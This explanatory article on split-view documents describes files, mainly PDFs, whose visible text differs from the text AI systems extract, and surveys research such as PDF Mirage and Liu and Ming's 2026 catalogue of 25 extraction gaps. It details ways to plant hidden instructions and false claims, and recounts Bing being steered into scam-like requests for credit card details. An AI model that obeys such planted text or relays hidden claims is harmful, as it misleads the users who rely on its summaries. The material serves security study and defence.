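# Split-view documents: when a human reviewer and an automated system read different content in the same file

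## What is a split-view document?

A split-view document is a file that shows a person one text and gives software another, where the difference matters to the decision at hand. The problem belongs to computer security and has grown more pressing as companies, courts and journals let AI systems review their documents first. Researchers have measured it best in PDFs, though web pages, emails and word-processor files can also hold two texts. Liu and Ming (2026) use the term in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* for PDFs that reach AI services, and it fits the other formats equally well.

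In a hypothetical example, a supplier emails a customer a service agreement as a PDF. The agreement renews every year unless the customer gives notice, and the page shows a notice period of 90 days. The customer's AI assistant, which summarises contracts for the legal department, receives text that gives the period as 30 days. It reports 30 days, a manager approves the summary, and someone puts the date in the calendar. Sixty days before renewal, the customer thinks it has a month left to give notice, but the deadline shown on the page passed a month ago.

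### From the file to the model

A PDF file contains instructions for drawing a page, such as which character to put at a given spot and in which font. Rendering means carrying out those instructions to produce the visible version, which is the page on the screen or on paper.

To get the text out of a file, a program called an extractor looks up which letter each stored character code stands for, which it can do without drawing the page. Liu and Ming describe how shapes in the font determine what appears on the screen, while a different table in the same file can independently determine which letters come out when someone searches or copies. The format's designers separated the two on purpose, so that documents with unusual fonts would stay searchable and work with tools for blind readers. The PDF standard, ISO 32000, does not require the displayed and extracted text to match.

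Optical character recognition (OCR) identifies letters by their shapes in an image of the page, so it starts with what a person would see. It takes more computing time than reading the text stored in the file.

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes a reply to the text it receives (many current models also accept images). When the legal department uploads the contract and asks for the notice period, a chain of software called the ingestion stack converts the file into text or page images and passes the result to the model with the question. This converted content is the machine version. Users do not ordinarily see it, so the manager can open the PDF and read the summary without seeing where between them the 90 became a 30.

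The manager's approval is an example of human-in-the-loop review, in which a person must check or approve an automated result before it takes effect. Here it protects the customer only if the manager goes back to the page and looks at that clause.

People can also receive the version that the automated system reads. A blind manager using a screen reader would typically hear the extracted text, and might well get 30 days too.

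### Soundness and completeness

Liu and Ming define the failure in terms of sets of claims. V(D) is the set of claims that a person can see in document D. X_e(D) is the set of claims in the text that extractor e produces from D. They then set out two properties:

- **Soundness:** X_e(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it.
- **Completeness:** X_e(D) leaves out no claim in V(D) whose absence would change the outcome of the task.

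A claim counts as material if its presence, absence or contradiction changes the facts that belong in a summary or the right answer to a question. In the contract, V(D) includes "the notice period is 90 days" and X_e(D) includes "the notice period is 30 days". Soundness fails because 30 contradicts 90. Completeness fails as well, since the 90 is nowhere in the extracted text. Small changes to the example pull the two properties apart:

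| What the extractor produces | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days in place of 90 | Fails | Fails |
| 90 days, plus an invisible line giving 30 | Fails | Holds |
| The contract without its notice clause | Holds | Fails |
| The full contract without its page numbers | Holds | Holds |

The model receives both figures when the file contains the invisible extra line, and it may use either. If the clause is missing from the text, even an assistant that works perfectly will report that the contract sets no notice period. The lost page numbers are also a difference between the page and the text, but they don't create a split view because they don't affect the decision.

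The subscript e matters because a file can be sound for one extractor and unsound for another. The customer and its outside lawyers could upload the same contract to two products and get different answers. Soundness also depends on the task. If the only question is who signed the contract, the 30 doesn't affect the answer.

Liu and Ming compare claims rather than words, since a word comparison can miss changes in meaning. Suppose the contract sets out notice periods in two columns, 90 days for the customer and 30 for the supplier. An extractor that takes the columns in the wrong order can return every word on the page and still attach the numbers to the wrong parties. Wrong reading order is one of several causes of the 25 extraction gaps (reproducible differences between the extracted text and the drawn page) in their catalogue.

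Determining V(D) takes some work because two PDF viewers can draw the same file differently. Liu and Ming rendered each test document in ten PDF tools, inspected the results by hand, and kept a document only if the planted claim was invisible in all ten. They also apply both properties to the model's answer to a task prompt q, written M_n(D, q), because a model can receive false text without repeating it. In the contract example the assistant does repeat it, so soundness fails for both the text it receives and its answer.

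### Hidden claims and hidden instructions

A hidden claim is false content in the machine version that a model reports as part of the document, such as the 30 in the contract. A hidden instruction is text in the machine version that tells the model what to do. For example, the supplier could have left the notice period alone and added an invisible sentence instructing the assistant to describe the termination terms as standard.

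Schneier's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* describes a real demonstration of the second kind. A researcher named Bargury made a document that looked like an official company policy on meetings, of the sort colleagues share through Google Drive. He hid 300 words of instructions for ChatGPT in it, in white, size-one type. In his video, the victim asks only for a summary of a recent meeting.

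Hidden instructions are a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants commands in material that a model will process for somebody else. The attack is called indirect because the commands don't come from the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) introduced the term. The attack is possible because the model receives the user's request and the document's text together, with no reliable boundary between what it should obey and what it should only process.

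Hidden instructions and hidden claims succeed or fail for different reasons. A hidden instruction works only if the model obeys it, so developers can train models to refuse, and a filter can search for phrases that sound like commands. A hidden claim can work even on an assistant that ignores every planted command. The assistant would still answer "30 days" because that is what its copy of the contract contains, and a filter is unlikely to catch an ordinary number in a contract clause. Liu and Ming planted harmless false claims and altered answers in their experiments, but did not test whether models follow planted commands.

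### Accidents, and motives other than fraud

A document can be split-view without anyone intending to deceive. A scanned contract is a picture, and scanning software often adds an invisible layer of OCR text behind it to make it searchable. If the software misreads a smudged 9 as a 3, the page shows 90 days but the text layer has 30. In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, a judge's short essay on court filings, Schlegel explains that people look at the picture while the computer works from the text.

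The other familiar accident is a failed redaction, in which someone draws a black box over a name and publishes the file with the text still underneath, where anyone can copy it. By Liu and Ming's definition this is a failure of soundness, since the extracted text contains a claim that the page does not show. Unlike the hidden 30 in the contract, which does harm because it is false, the hidden name does harm because it is true. An AI summary of the file could repeat the name to a reader who does not know it was secret. The US National Security Agency had already issued guidance on redacting PDFs by 2021, when *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files* cited it.

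Poorly made files can also be split-view documents. Liu and Ming found that some PDFs with missing font information still display correctly because viewers can work without it, while extractors guess and return different text.

A mismatch alone does not show that anyone meant to deceive. In Schlegel's example, a search of a brief finds words that do not appear on the page, and the judge has to wonder whether they are a glitch, a scanning artefact or something a party put there. Schlegel calls his essay a thought exercise and says he is not an expert in AI security, but courts have dealt with the failed redactions and leftover text he describes for years.

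Some people also hide text without seeking an advantage. Lin (2026) notes in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* that teachers put invisible instructions into assignments so that a student who pastes the assignment into a chatbot hands in an essay containing an absurd giveaway word.

### What the term leaves out

Some websites show one page to human visitors and another to search engines' crawlers, a practice security researchers call cloaking. The web server chooses which version to send based on clues such as the browser's self-description or the network address. Anyone who obtains both versions can compare their bytes. A split-view document is a single set of bytes, so the manager and the assistant in the example hold identical copies of the contract, with the same checksum. The difference in what they read remains when the file is emailed, archived or digitally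 signed, though signing is a separate problem. A web page can also be a split-view document if the server sends everyone the same code and that code includes text the browser does not display.

"Split view" has two other meanings in security. Browsers rely on public logs of the certificates that authenticate websites, and in a split-view attack, a log presents different histories to different observers. In research on training data, split-view poisoning exploits the delay between when someone compiles a list of web addresses and when someone else downloads the content at those addresses. An attacker changes the content in between, so the second person receives something the first never approved. In both cases, different content is delivered to different parties or at different times, whereas a split-view document is a single unchanged file that is read in two ways.

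### PDF Mirage

The idea is older than chatbots. *PDF Mirage* (Markwood, Shen and colleagues, USENIX Security 2017) described a "content masking attack". A font maps each stored character code to a drawn shape, and the attack rearranged this mapping so that the file held one word while the page displayed another. Many online services extracted the stored text, ignored the font, and avoided OCR because of the computation it required.

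Markwood and colleagues first targeted reviewer assignment. Large academic conferences match submissions to reviewers by comparing the distinctive words of a paper with those in each reviewer's publications. The researchers rebuilt the matching system of INFOCOM, a networking conference, trained it on 2,094 recent papers by 114 committee members of a security conference, and tested it on 100 more. They could steer a paper to a chosen reviewer by replacing its key words with that reviewer's, in the stored text only. They also tried aiming one paper at three reviewers at once. An author and a friendly reviewer could collude this way while the paper looked normal to everyone who opened it.

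The researchers next targeted Turnitin, the plagiarism checker. They stored gibberish in the file and used a font that displayed it as legible, copied prose. A fully scrambled text would look odd because it would match no earlier work, while honest writing shares stock phrases with other writing. They therefore left some of the text unscrambled, aiming for a similarity score of 5 to 15 per cent. They used ten published papers and report that the method evaded detection.

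To test search engines, they masked five well-known papers so that the text a reader saw was unrelated to the search terms that led to it. Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo all indexed the files. The attack succeeded against Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo but failed against Google, which also later removed the files from its index.

The evidence is uneven. The reviewer experiment used a reconstruction rather than a live conference. The Turnitin and search experiments used the real services, but with only ten and five papers, respectively. These two experiments still showed that commercial systems treated the text stored in a file as the text shown on the page. Audrey Campbell of Turnitin says in *Can Students Trick Turnitin?* that the company regularly updates its algorithms to deal with tricks, but this is a vendor's assurance rather than a test result.

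Markwood and colleagues also proposed a defence. Running OCR over a whole document means checking perhaps 50,000 to 75,000 characters, so they suggested drawing each character that the embedded fonts use, between 100 and 2,000 of them, and running OCR on those to see whether each shape matches its code. This catches a font that displays the wrong shape for a code, but it would miss white text on a white page, where the shapes and codes match.

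Later work treats the paper as a direct predecessor. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden prompts in PDF files, notes that a language model's software also reads one representation of a document while the user sees another. In *Exploiting PDF Obfuscation in LLMs, arXiv, and More*, Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) again used fonts, this time to attack language models. The main change since 2017 is the output. Plagiarism checkers returned a score and search engines returned a link, but an assistant returns a paragraph about a contract, and people act on it without opening the file.

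### The first demonstrations against chatbots

Language models also made it possible to put commands in the hidden text. The first public demonstrations date from early 2023, and sources disagree about whom to credit. Murray (2025) writes in *PhantomLint* that, to his knowledge, Mark Riedl was the first to identify the threat of hidden prompts in documents, in March 2023. Lin writes that the threat gained prominence the same month through Arvind Narayanan. Both describe hidden text on a personal web page that led Microsoft's Bing chatbot to produce false information.

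Riedl was not first. The developer Simon Willison (2023) linked to a Bing demonstration by Greshake and his co-authors on 1 March. Riedl's announcement, which The Decoder reproduces in *ChatGPT could quickly become the weak link in cybersecurity*, is dated 21 March. Lin gives no day for Narayanan, so Narayanan's place in the order is unknown, and Lin claims only that Narayanan made the threat prominent.

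Greshake's group began with mock applications and moved to Bing's chatbot once they had access. Vice, in *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*, explained that an attacker puts instructions on a web page in font size zero, and the chatbot reads them when it processes the page. An opt-in feature let Bing see pages open in the user's browser, so the user did not have to ask about the page. In one demonstration, the chatbot adopted a pirate accent and tried to find out the user's real name. The researchers also showed it asking for credit card details. Microsoft replied that the technique worked only in the preview version of its Edge browser.

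In a milder case, Riedl added white text on a white background to his academic profile, asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. Willison records that Bing then described him that way. This is a useful borderline case because the hidden text was an instruction, but the user received a false claim.

Split-view PDFs appeared soon after. Tom's Hardware, in *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*, described a web tool by Greshake that returned a copy of a person's résumé with a hidden note added, written as if by an expert recruiter.

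Chatbots have changed considerably since then. In June 2026, the trade site Search Engine World gave twelve assistants web pages containing a hidden instruction and asked each an innocent shopping question (*Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*). One assistant obeyed the instruction and three warned the user. The test was small, used near-identical pages about a pair of earbuds, and measured whether assistants obeyed instructions, not whether they would repeat a false figure.

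## How can one file hold two different texts?

In *Understanding UTF-8 in PDF 2.0*, Wyatt (2022), chief technology officer of the PDF Association, the format's industry body, explains that a PDF page is the end product of typesetting. Software has already worked out the shape and position of every letter, and the file records the result. To extract reliable text, a program may need extra information about which character each shape stands for, and the software that made the file has to supply it. Wyatt describes as a very common misunderstanding the belief that a PDF stores the words on its pages in Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's written characters, as a web page does.

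### Two paths from one character code

The supplier's contract stores "90" as two character codes. A PDF viewer uses each code to find a shape in the font (typographers call it a glyph), while an extractor has to find out which Unicode character the code stands for. The extractor has three places to look, in this order:

1. If the font comes with a /ToUnicode table, the extractor looks up the code there and returns whatever text the table gives.
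2. Without that table, the extractor turns to the font's encoding. This links codes to glyph names such as "nine", and a published list links the names to Unicode characters. Some fonts for Chinese, Japanese and Korean use numbered character collections in place of names.
3. If the encoding doesn't help either, the extractor can treat the code itself as a Unicode number.

The order comes from *Extraction of Text Content*, a clause of ISO 32000, the standard for PDF 1.7 (ISO, 2008). ISO confirmed that edition in 2023. The last step, returning the raw code, is Liu and Ming's description of what extractors do. The clause is less specific. If the other methods fail, "there is no way to determine what the character code represents", and the software may return any character code. Extractors disagree more further down the list because each developer fills the gaps differently.

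The viewer doesn't use the /ToUnicode table. It would draw the same 9 if the table were wrong, empty or missing.

This independence has everyday uses. Many fonts draw the letters "ffi" as one joined shape, and the table maps its single code to three letters so that a search for "office" works. In other files, the codes are only positions in the font. In the standard's example, which uses a Japanese font, the file would contain no information about what the shapes mean without the table. Adobe added the table in PDF 1.2, which Wyatt dates to November 1996. The clause on extraction lists searching, indexing and exporting as the operations that need it.

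Ordinary PDF software could not easily enforce a rule that the table must match the shapes. The table exists for cases where the software has no other way of determining what text a shape represents, so a person or an OCR program would have to check the table against the drawn page.

People who make accessible PDFs apply a rule that the extractable characters must match what the page shows, and testers have to check this. The PDF Association's *G2_F02 Special character with incorrect Unicode mapping* describes a file that fails the accessibility test because the page shows a circled arrow but the file's Unicode mapping gives a greater-than sign. A PDF that fails this test can still open, display and print normally.

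Liu and Ming do not regard the separation as a defect in the format, arguing that the boundary between PDFs and language models did not exist when the standard was written. This is a little too generous to the standard's authors, because the edition Liu and Ming cite dates from December 2020, three years after Markwood and colleagues had used the same separation to fool search engines and a plagiarism checker.

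### Four families of extraction gap

Liu and Ming sort their 25 extraction gaps into four families by cause:

| Family | Gaps | How the extracted text departs from the page | Needs hidden text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 3 | The file gives other text for visible characters | No |
| Hidden text | 11 | The file contains text that the viewer does not show | Yes |
| Reading order | 3 | The visible words come out in a different order | No |
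| Font decoding | 8 | Font information is missing, so extractors guess | No |

Most public discussion concerns white text on a white page, which belongs to the hidden-text family. In the other three families, which together contain 14 gaps, everything in the file that counts as text is visible on the page, so a search of the contract for invisible writing will find none, and a filter that strips hidden text will have nothing to remove.

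### Semantic override

In a semantic override, the file supplies text for a visible character or phrase, and the supplied text is different. The /ToUnicode table is one place to do this. Suppose the contract's font uses code 57 for the digit 9 and code 48 for 0:

| Code | Viewer draws | Extractor returns, correct table | Extractor returns, altered table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
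| Whole phrase | 90 days | 90 days | 30 days |

The altered contract looks the same as the correct one and contains no additional text. But the change is crude because the table applies to the whole font. The automated system reads every 9 in that font as a 3, so a contract that runs until 2029 seems to end in 2023, and clause 9 becomes a second clause 3. A careful manager might notice the strange date in the summary before noticing the wrong notice period.

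Markwood and colleagues had instead changed the shapes that a font draws for the stored character codes. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), a study of language models as reviewers of scientific papers, uses the same approach to make an instruction look like a copyright notice. A human reviewer sees the notice where the extractor finds the instruction.

PDF files can also supply different text through the /ActualText attribute, which applies to a marked stretch of the page rather than to a font. *Document Interchange*, a chapter of Adobe's PDF reference manual, says this replacement text is for characters in a nonstandard form, such as ligatures and illuminated letters. The PDF Association's *Glossary of accessibility terminology in PDF* says it is also for graphics that represent text and for correcting OCR errors.

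In one of Liu and Ming's illustrations, the page shows the word "SAFE" and the /ActualText attribute contains "FRAUD". The same attribute could change the contract's notice period without changing any other 9. The remaining gap in this family comes from applying /ActualText to single characters. Some extractors handle replacements only for whole stretches of text, so they return a mixture of visible and replacement characters, or strange spacing.

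An extractor that ignores /ActualText returns the visible word, "SAFE". Kirkpatrick (2016), writing from an Adobe address to a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, argued that such software violates the PDF standard. Liu and Ming tested ten viewers and libraries for both drawing and extraction, and five returned the replacement text. None of the six pipelines they tested for extraction alone did.

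### Hidden text

In all eleven hidden-text gaps, the file contains ordinary text that does not appear on the page. The text may be unpainted, fully transparent or the same colour as the background. It may be extremely small, flattened to zero height or squeezed to almost zero width. It may lie beyond the edge of the page, outside the region where the viewer is allowed to draw, underneath something else or on a layer that is switched off. Finally, the letters may serve only as a stencil for later drawing and leave no mark themselves.

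A PDF can contain invisible text. Text in a PDF has a rendering mode, which determines whether the viewer fills in the letter shapes, outlines them, does both or does neither. In the last mode, the viewer positions the letters but doesn't draw them. Murray notes that a user can still select such text with a mouse. An extractor that ignores the mode returns it like any other text.

Scanning software uses this mode for the invisible OCR layer described earlier. For scans with OCR errors, the PDF Association's *G2_06 ActualText provides correct extractable characters in place of OCR errors* recommends adding /ActualText with the correct words. An accessible scan can therefore contain an image, invisible text with OCR errors, and corrections to that text. Kirkpatrick, however, insisted that /ActualText must never represent OCR results.

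A viewer paints a page's contents in the order they appear in the file, so a black box that comes after the words covers them. The words remain extractable because an extractor has already decoded them by the time it reaches the box, which it usually ignores anyway. The redactions described earlier failed this way.

Extractors differ in what they leave out. Murray found that pdftotext, a common extraction program, skipped text in a switched-off layer but ChatGPT could read it. He got a similar result with text placed outside the full area of the page. The customer's lawyers could therefore check the contract with one program, see nothing wrong, and then upload it to a product that receives the extra line.

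Hidden text can be just a few characters. One of Liu and Ming's test documents displays the review code LARK-27 with an invisible XQ9 directly after it. The extractor returns LARK-27XQ9 as a single code.

### Reading order

A PDF gives each piece of text a position on the page, so the file can store the pieces in any order without changing how the page looks. The order often reflects how a program built the page. In an article on document search, the PDF Association shows two PDFs that look identical, with the phrase "final check" visible in both. A search finds the phrase in only one of them because the other file stores its words in a different order, and most search tools, including Adobe Acrobat's at the time of the article, followed the stored order.

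Suppose the contract puts the two notice periods in a table, with "Customer" and "90 days" in the top row and "Supplier" and "30 days" in the row below. An extractor that follows the order in the file could return any of these:

| Order in the file | Extracted text | Notice the customer seems to owe |
|---|---|---|
| Row by row | Customer 90 days Supplier 30 days | 90 days |
| Column by column | Customer Supplier 90 days 30 days | Unclear |
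| The two periods swapped | Customer 30 days Supplier 90 days | 30 days |

The printed table and the words are the same in each version, but an assistant reading the swapped version finds a clear statement that the customer must give 30 days' notice.

Liu and Ming tested reading order with a few reordered words, a two-column page and a three-column page. Their two-column page has six items in three rows, which they expect a person to read across as A, B, C, D, E, F. The file stores the left column before the right, so an extractor that follows the stored order returns A, C, E, B, D, F. That order is wrong for a table but would be right for a newspaper, where people read down one column and then the next. Whether the person and the extractor read different texts therefore depends on the kind of page, which a person sees at a glance but a program has to infer from spacing and lines.

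The order can change inside words too. *Invisible Ink* (Wermelinger, 2025), a talk at a conference for PDF developers, uses the example of "raptor" and "parrot", which have the same six letters. If the file places each letter separately, the page can show one word while the extracted text contains the other.

Some extractors ignore the file's order and reconstruct the text from the positions of the letters. Others can use tags, the labels that mark headings, paragraphs and tables for screen readers. The PDF Association's article recommends that search software follow the tags, or work out the order from the layout if there are none. But according to the association's glossary, an author can set the tagged order independently of the layout. A tagged contract therefore has three orders (on the page, in the file and in the tags), and an extractor that switches to the tags still relies on something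 the supplier controls.

### Font decoding

A semantic override gives the extractor the wrong text. In the font-decoding family, information that should identify the characters is missing or incomplete, so the extractor falls back on one of the weaker methods described above.

Two of the eight gaps involve Type 3 fonts, in which a small drawing program produces each character. Liu and Ming made a page that shows ABC in such a font, with no /ToUnicode table. The names attached to the three shapes are misleading, and read in order they give C, A, B. They opened the file with seven PDF loaders for LangChain, a framework that developers use to build applications on language models:

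| Loaders | Output for a page showing ABC |
|---|---|
| PyPDFium2, PDFMiner, Unstructured | ABC |
| PyMuPDF | CAB |
| PyPDF, Docling | The three glyph names, as raw labels |
| OpenDataLoader | Nothing |

A developer who swaps one loader for another, without touching the model, can therefore change what the model reads.

An ordinary comparison of two texts takes order into account, so it would flag a change from ABC to CAB, though a check that only counts letters would miss it. Liu and Ming go too far when they claim that no integrity check based on comparing differences would detect this change, because both strings contain the same letters.

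The other six gaps involve composite fonts, which can hold very large character sets. Each test file lacks one piece of the font's description. In one case, some extractors read the stored bytes in pairs and return Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters for a word that appears in English on the page. If this happened to the contract's notice clause, the assistant would receive nonsense instead of the number and might give a wrong answer or none. But a dishonest supplier would find it harder to produce a believable "30" this way than with a mapping table.

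Missing font information is usually an accident. According to Liu and Ming, academic papers made with LaTeX often contain fonts that lack a reliable /ToUnicode table. The problem dates back to at least 2004, when *Icelandic Character Encoding (and other Joys of PDF)* traced wrong characters, including stray angle brackets, in the output of PDFTextStream, an extraction program, to a malformed font in an ordinary Icelandic PDF. Google's HTML version of the file contained the same brackets.

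In an article about files without Unicode mappings, the PDF Association warns that the worst outcome is extracted text that looks plausible but is wrong, because the extractor reports no error and the next program accepts the result. An error such as brackets in the middle of a word is easier to notice.

### How Liu and Ming found the 25 gaps

Liu and Ming searched the PDF format itself rather than collecting known tricks. The PDF standard, ISO 32000, is a long prose document, so they worked from the Arlington PDF Model, which lists the format's objects and permitted values in machine-readable tables. They used a language model to go through the tables and suggest places where two PDF programs might reasonably behave differently. They required it to quote the table entry behind each suggestion, and they treated the suggestions only as hypotheses to test.

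They then built small PDFs around the proposals that could affect either the drawn page or the extracted text, and ran them through several open-source PDF programs:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Groups of test files | 532 |
| Groups on which at least two programs differed, in the drawn page or the text | 154 |
| Groups on which the extracted text differed | 72 |
| Confirmed extraction gaps | 25 |

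The drop from 72 to 25 came mostly from merging test groups that produced the same wrong output for the same reason. Liu and Ming made one test document for each distinct cause and kept it only if the page looked stable, the extractor returned some text that differed from the page, and a single mechanism explained the difference.

This procedure selects cases in which PDF programs read the same file differently, so it could miss a mechanism that makes all of them misread a file in the same way. Liu and Ming do not claim that the catalogue is complete.

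The total also depends on how finely the gaps are divided. The three-column gap is a denser version of the two-column one, and the two Type 3 gaps differ mainly in the length of the test word. The counts of 11 hidden-text gaps and 3 semantic overrides are therefore weak evidence of which family is more dangerous, especially since a single altered mapping table can change every figure in a contract.

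Small artificial files might also behave differently from real documents. To check this, Liu and Ming transferred all the semantic-override and hidden-text gaps into an existing PDF without changing how its first page looked. Each planted marker appeared in the output of at least one of six extraction pipelines. They did not repeat this check for reading-order or font-decoding gaps.

Liu and Ming looked in seven earlier works on related attacks and found no direct precedent for 14 of the 25 gaps. These 14 are two semantic overrides, four kinds of hidden text, two reading-order gaps and six font-decoding gaps. The number of gaps that need no hidden text is also 14, but the two groups only partly overlap.

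The claim of novelty is slightly overstated. One of the four hidden-text gaps puts words outside the region where the viewer may draw. Murray's *PhantomLint*, which is not among the seven works compared, had already described shrinking that region to nothing and tested the method in a PDF. Wermelinger's slides, also outside the comparison, list /ActualText in a talk that covers hidden prompts in CVs. The composite-font gaps are the least familiar part of the catalogue, but they are also among the least useful for planting a chosen false claim.

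### The same gap in web pages

Web pages store their text as Unicode, so there is no /ToUnicode table to alter. The PDF Association's glossary notes that HTML, the language of web pages, has no equivalent of /ActualText either. But a web page's author can still control how the stored characters look by choosing the font.

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, define a malicious font as one that draws at least one character as something else, such as a "b" for a stored "a". They used such fonts to plant instructions in web pages and PDFs. The instructions tried to make language models insert a company slogan or a political viewpoint into their answers. The reported success rates were higher for PDFs:

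| Planted content | PDF | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| Company slogan | 70% | 47% |
| Political viewpoint | 63% | 20% |

Xiong and colleagues suspect that the surrounding HTML code probably interfered. In their test of frequency, one planted copy succeeded 10 per cent of the time, and more copies raised the rate to as much as 50 per cent. Slogans near the top of a document worked 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for those near the bottom.

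An attempt counts as a success in these figures only if the model receives the stored text and follows it, so a failure does not show that the model read the visible version. The study tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, which newer systems have replaced, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often current models would follow such text. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the model, because a current system that reads a page's stored characters will receive the same text, whatever it does with it.

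Most ways of hiding text in a PDF have a counterpart on the web. Murray lists text in the background colour, tiny or transparent text, text far off the edge of the screen, and text underneath an image. HTML also has a setting that removes text from the display, and another that hides it but leaves an empty space. Many emails are written in HTML, so they can hide text in any of these ways that the mail program supports.

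Comments are a simpler case. They are notes that programmers leave in a page's code, and browsers do not display them. Xiong and colleagues mention comments as a possible place for hidden instructions but did not test them. A comment will reach a model if the program supplying the page passes on its source code, but should not if the program first reduces the page to its displayed text.

### Invisible characters and word-processor files

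Unicode contains characters with no visible shape. Some have legitimate uses, such as controlling how neighbouring letters join in certain scripts. They can occur in plain text, so a chat message or a pasted paragraph can contain something its reader can't see, even without special fonts or layout. Liu and Ming leave these zero-width characters out of their catalogue, which covers only differences between what a PDF displays and what text extraction returns.

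There is less evidence about what happens to invisible characters before the text reaches a model. *Ultraviolet*, a comparison of PDF extraction tools by the company OneOffTech, reports that some outputs turned invisible characters into ordinary spaces, which split words apart. This might destroy a hidden message, but it would also damage the visible text.

Word-processor files can hide text with white letters or very small type, and Microsoft Word also has a formatting option that hides text outright. Thomson Reuters, which sells an AI assistant for lawyers, covers both Word documents and PDFs in its account of hidden instructions in legal files. Nobody has published a catalogue for Word comparable to Liu and Ming's for PDF.

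Murray suggests that his detection tool could handle Word files by converting them to PDF first. That would work only if the conversion preserved the hidden text. Word can omit hidden text when it prints or exports a document, in which case the tool would find nothing suspicious in the PDF, but an assistant that opened the original Word file could still read the hidden text.

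## How often do AI services read the version people cannot see?

In spring 2026, Liu and Ming tested seven commercial AI services and found that all of them read the hidden version of some PDFs. The least exposed service repeated false text from 12 of the 25 extraction gaps, and the most exposed from 21, when tested through the companies' official developer interfaces. The researchers built every test file to mislead, so these figures don't show how often services receive such files.

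### The test files

Liu and Ming made two sets of files. The first contains 25 one-page PDFs, one for each gap, and each file has a unique, meaningless marker. They ran these files through 16 PDF tools, without a language model, to see whether the output contained the marker or other wrong text they had predicted.

The second set, for the AI services, has 36 pairs of a file and a task. In the summary task, the page shows a short news article, for example about a library reopening after repairs, while the extracted text makes a claim that the visible article doesn't. The service must write two or three sentences for a daily news brief. In the question task, the page and the extracted text give different short answers, such as LARK-27 and LARK-27XQ9. Thirteen gaps have a summary file, and eleven of those also have a question file. The other twelve gaps have only a question file.

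The researchers sent each pair to each service ten times, in separate requests. They scored summaries by searching for several keywords from the planted claim, then read every apparent success themselves. A summary that only warned about hidden text did not count as a success. For the question task, the answer had to match the planted one exactly.

The control runs used every file with the gap removed and the visible story and request unchanged. Each pair of file and request was run five times on all seven services, and none of these 1,260 runs produced a planted claim or answer. A model is unlikely to produce LARK-27XQ9 without reading it, so the controls matter mostly for the summaries, where a model might have used the keywords by chance.

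### One success in ten

A gap counts as exposed on a service if a single call succeeds, so an unreliable attack can look dependable. A gap that worked in only one call out of 20 on average would still succeed at least once in ten calls 40 per cent of the time. For the eleven gaps with two files, which had 20 calls, that chance rises to 64 per cent.

The repeat data show that this happened rarely:

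| Task | Combinations of gap and service | At least 1 success in 10 | At least 8 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 91 | 69 | 65 |
| Question | 161 | 100 | 96 |

Only eight combinations succeeded in one to seven of their ten calls. Discarding them would reduce the seven services' combined total of 113 exposed gaps by at most eight. The true success rate of any one combination is less certain, because each was tried only ten times. Liu and Ming calculate that ten successes out of ten are compatible with a rate of 72 to 100 per cent, and eight out of ten with 49 to 94 per cent. All ten calls also used the same file, so repeated success with that file doesn't show that ten different documents would mislead the service.

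The wording of the question task may have raised the numbers. The task required the service to return exactly the short answer "and nothing else", so a model that detected something odd about LARK-27XQ9 could not mention it without breaking the instruction. An assistant answering a manager's ordinary question about a contract would be freer to add a warning.

Other features of the scoring lower the numbers. Suppose a service receives both the visible 90-day notice period and the invisible 30-day one, and answers "90". The scoring counts this as no exposure, although the false text reached the model and might have affected the answer to a different question.

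### Results for PDF tools

Every gap worked on at least one of the 16 tools, and every tool was exposed to at least nine gaps. Ten of the tools both draw pages and extract text, so the researchers could compare each tool's text with its own drawing:

| Tools that draw and extract | Exposed gaps | Tools that only extract | Exposed gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDFium | 22 | PyPDF | 20 |
| MuPDF | 19 | Docling | 18 |
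| PDF Expert | 19 | PDFMiner | 17 |
| PDFBox | 18 | Unstructured | 17 |
| Poppler | 17 | OpenDataLoader | 11 |
| Foxit | 16 | LlamaParse | 10 |
| PDF.js | 15 | | |
| Xpdf | 12 | | |
| Ghostscript | 11 | | |
| Adobe Acrobat | 9 | | |

PDFium, at the top of the list, is the engine Google Chrome uses to display PDFs. For 22 of the 25 files, the content it displayed differed from the content it extracted.

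Acrobat's count of 9 overstates how well it did, because its text export failed on several of the font-decoding files, and Liu and Ming count an error or missing text as a separate outcome, neither exposed nor clean. Missing text also partly explains the low counts for LlamaParse and OpenDataLoader, both designed for language models.

The altered mapping table, which turned every 9 in the contract into a 3, worked on seven of the ten drawing tools and all six other tools. All ten drawing tools also output hidden text that was shrunk to almost nothing, made fully transparent, or squeezed to almost no width.

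### Results for AI services

Liu and Ming chose the most capable model from each company that accepted PDFs through an official API in March 2026. (An API is the connection through which other companies' software sends requests to a model.) They also tested each company's web chat, the version most people use, by hand:

| Model | Exposed gaps, official API | Exposed gaps, web chat |
|---|---|---|
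| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 21 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 (xAI) | 17 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 17 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 15 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu AI) | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 12 | 0 |

The services differed widely in which kinds of gap they were exposed to. GPT-5.4 was exposed to all the semantic overrides and all the hidden text. Ten of Gemini's twelve gaps were hidden text, so a good filter for hidden text would have removed most of its exposure. Liu and Ming contradict themselves about the other two. They report no successful font-decoding attack on Gemini in one passage but list font decoding among its failures in another. Qwen is the only service they single out as exposed to all three reading-order gaps.

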